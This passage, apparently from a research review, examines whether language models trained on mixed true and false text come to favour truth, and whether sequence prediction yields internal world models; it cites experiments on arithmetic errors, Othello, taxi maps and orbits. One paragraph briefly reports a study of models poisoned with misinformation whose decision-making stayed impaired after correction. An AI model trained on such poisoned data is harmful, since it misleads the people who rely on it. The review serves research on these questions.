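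Krestnikov measured the 59.0% on problems from the training corpus, where the 50% benchmark is exact. A separate set of runs used 500,000 texts and tested the models on new problems. In these runs, among solutions of equal length, the share for random errors rose from 15.1% at 3.5 million parameters to 45.5% at 86 million, and first clearly passed 50% at 418 million, where it was 56.8%. That last model uses the newer Qwen3 design. A GPT-2 model of almost the same size reached 51.2%, with one of its two runs at 50.1%, so the design may matter as much as the size. The share for coherent errors stayed within about two and a half points of 50% throughout these runs.

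### Longer false systems

If compression caused the preference for correct answers, that preference should be stronger when the false system takes more bits to describe. Two experiments tested this prediction.

In the multi-rule test, the corpus picks one of several false rules at random for each problem. The models preferred the correct answer in 79.1% of pairs with two false rules and 90.1% with ten, but adding rules also divides the errors among more forms, which alone makes each one easier to beat. The correct answer's share of the total was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that every extra rule strengthens the preference. The fall to 38.7% doesn't show that extra rules weaken it, since these were the 3.5-million-parameter models, which struggle with the sums in any case.

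The description-length ladder applies the same idea at all four model sizes, lengthening the false system from a single rule in steps labelled L = 1, 4, 16 and 64. At 86 million parameters, the model's preference for the correct answer over the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as L increased. Its preference for the correct answer over all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.9% at the first step, then stayed roughly flat at 52.6% and 51.3%.

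The exception mentioned above is L = 1. A single false rule is as coherent as an error can be, so models should have preferred the correct answer about 50% of the time. They preferred it more often at every size, with rates of 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% from the smallest models to the largest. Models can therefore favor the correct answer somewhat even when the false rule is consistent. Perhaps this false rule was harder to learn than the correct one, which would fit the decline with size, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

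Krestnikov also measured how well gzip compresses the correct and the wrong solutions. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher when the correct solutions had a larger compression advantage (rank correlation 0.67). But four of the nine were multi-rule conditions, where extra rules both make the wrong text more varied and inflate pair accuracy. Across the five multi-rule results, the correlation between the compression advantage and the share was −0.90, although five points are too few to establish a reversal. Compression motivated these experiments, but they have not measured whether it causes models to prefer correct answers.

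### Errors a model can learn to predict

The learnable-selector test arguably best isolates predictability. For a product a × b, the false answer is the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and a digit calculated from the problem determines which one. Krestnikov scored these models against the same list of false strings as the models trained on random errors. At 474 million parameters, the truth's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with the learnable pattern. The contrast held up to 3.08 billion parameters, with the truth roughly 5 points above the benchmark for random errors and 7 below it for the learnable pattern.

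This agrees with the two-part code, which needs extra bits for a false answer only when the problem doesn't reveal it. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, the models learned less of it, and the truth's share returned to about 50%. A rule behind the errors matters only if the model being trained can use it to predict them. In another condition, a scrambling function that the models couldn't compute on new problems chose the false answer, and the models treated these errors like random ones. At 474 million parameters, the truth's shares in the two cases were 49.1% and 49.6%.

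(Those last two figures cover all the test problems, while the 54.9% is for solutions of equal length. That the random-error result falls from 54.9% to 49.6% when the other problems come in shows how delicate the effect is.)

The truth still had more probability than the specific false answer that the pattern selected, with 65.1% of the probability shared between the two, so the 43.4% doesn't mean that the models came to believe the false answer. A model that had fully learned the pattern would give the two answers equal probability, and one that had learned none of it would give the truth about 91%, so these models had partly learned it. Combining the two averages suggests, very roughly, that 23% of the probability was on the selected false answer and a third was on other false answers that the corpus never gave for that problem. The models may simply have been less certain of the correct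 product. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models' arithmetic skill may have differed.

False systems in the real world also contradict other things people know. Krestnikov extended the coherent-error tasks with checks that draw on a different kind of problem, and pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. This is a promising sign that contradictions between subjects can expose a consistent falsehood, but nobody has measured how much of the rise reflects a preference for truth.

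### Majorities and sampling

When all the false texts follow a single rule, probability isn't split among different wrong answers, so pair accuracy is a fair test of which answer the model favours. The models followed the majority. Those with 3.5 million parameters favoured the false answer in 52.8% of pairs when half of the texts were false, 72.2% when 60% were false, and 90.4% when 80% were false. These figures don't show that the models exaggerate majorities, because a model that perfectly copied a mix of 40% correct and 60% false texts would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem, and so favour it in every pair.

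Even when random errors outnumber correct solutions in the training data, models give the correct solutions more probability than their share of the data. With two random errors for each correct solution, that share was 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter models gave correct solutions 44.9% of the probability. With four errors for each correct solution, the share was 20% and the models gave them 36.1%. Errors still received most of the probability in both cases.

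But people usually see one answer from a model, not its whole distribution, and the way the program picks that answer can favour the truth. Developers control the choice with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the example with four false forms, the truth comes out 50% of the time at T = 1 and 80% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely answer, which here is the truth, approaches 100%. *Transcendence* (2024) proves more generally that if a single source is right except when it picks an output at random, a model trained on it will outperform it at a low enough temperature, unless the source always picks at random.

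In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the effect using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When the model always gave its likeliest answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. So the model had learned how often the experts gave each answer, and always choosing the likeliest one worked like a vote among them.

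Krestnikov's models show a similar pattern when they write out solutions. The 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% for those trained on a coherent false rule. For differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%. Both groups failed entirely at long arithmetic. Among smaller models, only tests of written solutions distinguished the two conditions on the main corpus, because the correct answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is below half.

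No vote can remove an error that most writers share, and low temperatures make it worse. If 60% of the probability is on one false answer and 40% on the truth, a temperature of 0.5 raises the false answer to 69%. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often do share their misconceptions, and describe another way for a model to do better than its sources. For two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if

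the average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) over the questions is greater than 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question and g is the chance that this expert wrote the text about it. In other words, people have to write more about what they know. Say doctors are right about some medical question 90% of the time and other people 10% of the time, always with the same misconception. If doctors write 70% of the texts, 66% of the texts are correct. If they write 30%, only 34% are. In the simulations, too, models became accurate when there were many experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, even if each knew a small fraction of the facts. The model still follows the majority here, but expertise has made the majority right.

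### Beyond arithmetic

Krestnikov tried to extend the finding to ordinary prose by replacing names, places and similar items in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, the models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth over a coherent alternative. When the replacements were random, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but a model that only copied frequencies would do so in nearly all of them, so the 70% figure can't be interpreted.

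In a second attempt, Krestnikov replaced only a single item in each paragraph, so it was possible to list all the alternatives, 2,764 on average. There were so many false strings that their combined probability far exceeded that of the correct one, even in models trained only on the unaltered text. In those models, the correct string's share was between 1.7% and 5.6%, when it should have been near 100%. The evidence that models prefer truth to random errors therefore comes only from mathematics.

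Studies of larger models also find that when the training text contains two consistent accounts, the model prefers the one with more support in that text, though it may give some sources more weight than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five wordings of each biography and compared the probabilities of the two versions of every fact. Comparing pairs is sound here because each fact has only one competing version. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel-style version 63.9% of the time, and correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences themselves read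 like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching styles.

The experiment can show where a preference for a source comes from, but not whether models prefer truth as such, because the people are fictional and neither biography is true. Li and colleagues attributed facts to two groups of invented newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each group. They then tested the model on people for whom there were no supporting texts. The model favoured the two groups about equally when they had equal support, but when nine of every ten supporting texts agreed with one group, it favoured that group on the new people too. Varying the support could also cancel or reverse the model's original preference for newspaper style over novel style. A model can therefore use agreement between texts on some questions to learn which sources to follow on others. This favours true claims when accurate sources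 agree with one another and have a recognisable style, but it would favour a well-written body of propaganda in the same way.

A model may still store the account it doesn't give as its answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 fictional people with conflicting biographies and 1,000 without. They applied each model's final output step to the activations at every layer to get a provisional prediction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty about the answer fell in the same way with and without a conflict until around layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in a model trained on one biography per person, but rose in the model trained on two. Replacing the output of a single late attention layer with its counterpart from the conflict-free model switched the answer to the other biography in 21% of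 cases for GPT-2 XL and in 59–67% for the other three models. With real facts and altered versions of them, the best rates were only 14–43%, so the method seems to miss much of how models store conflicts about the real world.

Models stop giving a correct answer they had already learned when enough new text contradicts it. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued training 0.5- to 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on many restatements of 52 facts and of a false alternative to each, such as an atomic number of 78 for gold instead of 79. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the restatements were false, 27–33% of the time when half were, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were. At every setting, roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version.

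After training on a 50/50 mix, therefore, the models favoured the correct answer at least as much as the false one. They had already seen the correct facts in their original training, and only the added text was evenly balanced, so this result doesn't show that truth has an advantage of its own. When all the new text was false, the models' preferences began to shift after only about 100,000 tokens. Churina and colleagues also found that preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the facts a model has read most often were the hardest to dislodge.

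A model's preference for the correct answer may not fully measure the damage from false training text. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared models poisoned with misinformation collected from Facebook with control models given matching truthful text. Both then received the same truthful correction. The poisoned models could recover the right factual answer without recovering the ability to make decisions that depended on it, even where the corrected controls made those decisions competently.

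## Does predicting sequences produce a model of the world behind them?

Nobody can list the true state of the world behind each sentence of ordinary text, so researchers study smaller worlds, such as a board game, a street grid or a solar system, where they can calculate the true state at every token. Models that predict sequences from these worlds well usually contain a readable representation of the current state, and some demonstrably use it. They are much less likely to contain the general rules that a scientist would use to explain that state.

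### A board that nobody showed the model

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, so the model never received the rules or the state of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened on square C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

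Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as empty, black or white from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained model. Small nonlinear networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained model. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong moves per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

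*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they labelled discs "black" or "white". The model represents a disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, and these roles swap every turn. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for "black" and "white". Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher's labels don't match how the model represents the state.

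The model's internal board explains only part of its play. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nearly every empty square may be legal at that stage, so the model could be relying largely on a shortcut, although editing the board still changed its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives a clearer example of a model that represents the board without using it. A one-layer model chose legal moves about 95% of the time and had a linearly readable representation of the board, but its choice of moves didn't depend on that representation, whereas a four-layer model's did.

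### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text encode where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.911 for places around the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Probes for the release years of songs, films and books scored 0.885.

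A probe could do well here even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn a latitude and longitude for each country from its training labels and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so random guessing scores 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries left out, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. For New York boroughs left out of training, the error was 0.433, so there is little sign of a street-level map.

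Gurnee and Tegmark call these representations ingredients of a world model, because a full world model would also cover causes and change. Coordinates and release dates are fixed, but to follow a story or an argument, a model also has to track a state that changes as the text goes on, and it usually has to infer that state from incomplete evidence.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated what an ideal observer should believe about such a state, then looked for those beliefs in a transformer's activations.

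They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Their simplest example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit, either 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who knows the pattern but starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each token x, the observer updates this list of probabilities, η, to

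η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another.

If the first token is 0, it is either the fixed 0 or the random digit, which is 0 half the time. The fixed 0 is therefore twice as likely, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is 1, the observer can be certain that the random digit comes after it.

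After "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "10", but there it is because the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "01", while after "10" it is 1 with probability 3/4. An observer who remembered only the next-token probabilities would predict that later token less well, so next-token training can reward information about the more distant future. However, a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the theory doesn't prove that it must hold the whole belief at each position. Shai and colleagues treated the claim that it does as a hypothesis to test.

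Their main test used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an observer of this process can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear probe to map its activations to points in the triangle. The points reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs not used in the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

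In a second process, many of the 36 possible beliefs gave the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The full pattern was spread over several layers and was absent from the last one. The activations therefore held information about the process that the model's next-token predictions didn't show. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer used the beliefs to make its predictions.

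In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on real language models. They gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, 20,000-token prompts from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer each one from the prompt. Probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Putting an unrelated belief into the relevant part of the activations made the predictions much worse, while control edits that kept the right belief did little harm.

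For most combinations of model and process, a separate readout from the activations also predicted the next token better than the model's own output did. This suggests that the output uses the information in the activations imperfectly. The comparison somewhat favors the readout, because Balcells and colleagues trained it on the true probabilities, which the model never received.

Ordinary text is a harder case because many hidden variables affect it at once. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction changed to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained on the documents partly tracked the hidden direction. A probe identified it 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer with full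 knowledge of the writing process. The R² for beliefs was only 0.49, and a control model that had learned nothing about the ring still reached 0.41, so most of that score came from recognising how each direction affects the text. The hidden variable provided only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token. Dalla Riva's theory would predict roughly this kind of faint, partial representation for a distinction that saves so few bits.

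### Good directions from an impossible map

A probe can identify the right state at each moment even if the model's predictions don't fit together into one consistent world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this consistency using data on taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned each ride into a sequence with an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with some random variation, and random walks through the streets.

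The models did very well by the usual standards. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But those standards can be very easy to meet. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

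A better test can be built on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states. In the simplest description of such a system, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

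| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection identified by probe | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch fails the pair. A low score alone might therefore reflect small variations around that threshold. The reconstructed maps make this explanation less likely. The researchers drew a map from routes that the random-walk model generated, using real streets wherever the routes permitted. The map included streets that passed over other streets, and streets labelled northwest that ran east. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the model's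 error rate, was much closer to the real one.

They also forced the models off course by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid trips from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% of trips with half its turns replaced. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the first model's training data had no examples of recovering from one. Likewise, an Othello model trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as it faced unexpected moves, while one trained on random games did well. The random walks and games covered a much wider range of situations. This fits Dalla Riva's point about contexts that the training data never include.

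### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which is designed to test whether a model that has learned how planets move can use what it learned to answer a different question about them. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in some ways rather than others. For example, if a model has learned that move sequences in a board game stand for board positions, it should extrapolate from one position to another.

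The probe starts with a proposed world model, a rule that assigns a state to every input sequence. The researchers invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. After repeating this with 100 invented tasks, they calculate two numbers:

- respecting state (R-IB) = the probability of the same prediction, given that two inputs share a state
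- distinguishing state (D-IB) = 1 − the probability of the same prediction, given that two inputs have different states

If two orders of play lead to the same Othello board, and a task labels that board 1, a model that extrapolates by board should learn the label from one order and apply it to the other. Vafa and colleagues used one score for whether a model treats sequences with the same state alike and another for whether it distinguishes different states. Both are necessary because a model that labeled every board 1 would do perfectly on the first but distinguish nothing. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

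A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on games did not make the model more likely to extrapolate from the state of the board. This may be compatible with the finding that probes can read the board almost perfectly, because the probes learned from a great many games and the fine-tuned model had only 100 examples. A model can contain information about the board without generalising from it first. When the new task had more data, training on games helped a lot. The trained transformer could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained one.

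The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the models often produced boards with some squares wrong but the correct set of legal next moves, so they had recovered about as much of the board as next-move prediction needed.

For the planetary experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the size of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton,

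F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's answers. In one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Each of the other four samples gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

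In the main simulations, the planets are so light compared with their suns that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The force depends on that mass, which can hardly be inferred from the orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. The formula was again wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance, so the difficulty of inferring mass can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

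They ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the full path of a planet and the force at ten points, without saying that these values were forces, and had it predict the values at the remaining points. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law had certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, but they didn't apply it to the unlabelled numbers.

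### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of three problems with how its designers set it up.

The first was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, so the model had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned it only roughly. A linear readout of position from its token representations had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on the square of the distance. In small experiments with simple waves, a model with twice as many bins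 needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this, but lets small errors build up. Each error in a predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and soon the model predicts that the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the model more tolerant of such errors. With a well-chosen noise level, the version with continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than the binned version at every amount of data tested.

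After both changes the model still did not represent forces precisely. The third change was to shorten its memory. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions and the acceleration a are enough to find the next position, at least for a short time step Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

When the model was given only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes for the size and shape of the elliptical orbit reached 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian model in effect fits an ellipse to the past path and continues along it.

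This shows that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent forces, so the earlier failure wasn't inevitable, but it isn't evidence that prediction leads to Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of those laws. All their orbits also had the same central mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, which is an easier target than the law Vafa and colleagues tested for. And even if a linear probe can recover the force from the model, the model may not use it when learning a new task.

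The Keplerian model also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. So prediction improved while the representation of the force got worse, which is one of the results that would count against the representation claim. But the representation of the ellipse improved, and ellipses correctly describe these orbits. The model with the lower loss had learned something true that was useful for its data. It lacked the more general law, which would still hold if a second heavy planet pulled the first one off its ellipse.

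### What perfect prediction would settle

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole set of legal sequences if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. A model that met this condition could not have an incoherent map. But the condition covers every legal sequence, including detours that no training route contained, and the study shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on typical routes while falling far short of it.

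Even perfect prediction wouldn't identify the mechanism that produced the data. As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same statistics. Their hidden states and rules differ, but no sequence of tokens, however long, can distinguish them. The data do determine which pasts lead to different futures, and a perfect predictor has to keep these distinctions. A model gains nothing more from learning the general rules behind them unless those rules improve its predictions or are easier to learn than the alternatives. For example, if orbits were more complicated, a general rule might be easier to learn than a list of ellipses.

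Language models have one advantage over a transformer trained on orbits. They don't have to infer the law of gravity from the paths of planets, because their training data include physics textbooks. But the data also include astrology, which the models have to predict as well.

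## Why would a text predictor learn to tell true statements from false ones?

A passage of astrology is easier to predict once a model has recognised it as astrology. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the same holds for falsehood in general. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones. If a document begins by calling the moon landing a hoax, a model that can detect the falsehood can give more probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat. Learning to tell true statements from false ones therefore lowers the model's ordinary prediction loss.

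### Do false statements cluster?

As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used articles from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators labelled how certain each event is. They kept 71,274 events labelled "certainly true" or "certainly false", from 2,913 articles. About 2.1% were certainly false. If those were spread randomly across the articles, two events from the same article would both be certainly false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

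This is weaker support than it sounds, because the annotators judged each event from the text alone and labeled it "certainly false" if the text presents it as not having happened. In the sentence "The garrison never surrendered", the surrender gets that label, even though the sentence may be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took the documents from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, nearly a third of them military conflicts, although Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles. In this corpus, therefore, events that didn't happen cluster together, and an encyclopedia article can mention several of those without making a false claim.

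The clustering is also slight. Learning that one event is certainly false raises the chance that another event in the same article is certainly false from about 2% to about 4%. Since such events are rare, one event's label gives on average only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's. False claims plausibly cluster much more strongly on the open web, where a page that denies the moon landing usually makes other false claims too, but these figures don't measure that.

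### What the distinction is worth in bits

To work out the reward exactly, Ravfogel and colleagues built a set of artificial texts. Each text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. The subjects might be "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", with "Paris" and "British" as the correct attributes. A share ρ of the texts are true, meaning both attributes are correct. In the rest, both attributes are random.

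Consider a model that has memorised all the facts but ignores whether the sequence is true. Its best probability for the correct second attribute is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where |A| is the number of possible attributes, and its best probability for each of the others is (1 − ρ) / |A|. A model that knows the sequence is true can predict the second attribute with certainty, at a cost of 0 bits. If it knows the sequence is false, it can only spread its probability evenly, at a cost of log2|A| bits. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving from knowing which kind of sequence it is approaches

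H2(ρ) = ρ × log2(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) × log2(1/(1 − ρ))

With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, a model that doesn't distinguish true sequences from false ones has a loss on the second attribute of about 1 bit in a true sequence and nearly always 10 bits in a false one. Making the distinction lowers these losses to 0 and 9 bits, a reduction of about 1 bit in either case. At ρ = 0.99, it reduces the average loss by only 0.08 bits.

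This quantity is L(z), the source assignments in Krestnikov's two-part code. If neighbouring answers share a source, the first answer reveals the source of the second, so the code doesn't have to specify it.

At ρ = 0.99, false sequences are 1% of the data but account for 82% of the total saving. Recognising a false sequence saves 6.64 bits, while recognising a true one saves just 0.0145 bits, because the model would have been nearly certain of the correct attribute anyway. So when most of the training text is accurate, a truth signal lowers the loss mainly by improving the prediction of falsehoods. The model's memorised facts already predict the true continuations, and the signal adds information about when to give those facts less probability.

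In this world, the same pressure to predict text that leads a model to represent truth also makes it less truthful after a false statement, so the representation claim and the statement claim are more closely connected than they first appeared.

### How one layer can check a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked at how a very small transformer computes the signal. Their simplest model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which divides the resulting vector by its length. After training, each token contributes two terms to that average:

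- subject x contributes −α1 e(x) + β1 u(g(x))
- attribute y contributes α2 e(g⁻¹(y)) − β2 u(y)

Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y. The direction e(x) represents x as an input token, and u(y) is the direction that raises the logit of y. The αs and βs are positive strengths that the model learns. In words, a subject adds its remembered attribute and subtracts itself, and an attribute adds its matching subject and subtracts itself.

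For "France, Paris", the remembered and observed Paris terms cancel, as do the two France terms. For "France, Rome", nothing cancels, so the sum contains plus Paris, minus Rome, minus France and plus Italy. If all four strengths are 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

The normalisation step turns the difference in length into a difference in confidence. When the model reaches "Churchill's nationality", the vector also contains a remembered "British". After a true pair the vector is short, so dividing by its length leaves "British" with a relatively high logit and the softmax gives a sharp prediction. After a false pair the vector is longer, which lowers the logit for "British". The leftover "Paris" has exactly the same logit, so the model can't favour either.

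Normalisation also lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones. The leftovers from false pairs point in many different directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate the pairs without normalisation. With normalisation, a probe can use a fixed component of each vector that marks the token's position in the sequence. With all the strengths at 1, and ignoring the layer's smaller position-dependent outputs, the vector at the second subject has a length of 1.25 after a true pair and 1.41 after a false one. Dividing by these lengths reduces a position component of 1 to 0.80 after a true pair and 0.71 after a false one, so a probe with a threshold of 0.75 can separate them.

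### Facts first, truth later

A model can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't learned, so the truth signal should appear after the facts do. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this by training all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty in both true and false sequences. Only after about 7,500 batches could a linear probe separate true sequences from false ones, and this ability appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability in false sequences. The probe's final AUROC was about 0.91. In a model with 32 numbers per token instead of 256, the AUROC stayed at chance.

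The signal took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer, but it emerged even when only one sequence in a thousand was false. It never appeared when none were false, because the first pair no longer helped with the prediction and the model learned to attend only to the second subject. A model that has read only true statements may therefore learn every fact without learning to represent truth. In the simpler version, however, where the attention is fixed, true and false pairs became separable even without false training data, as a by-product of how the layer learns facts.

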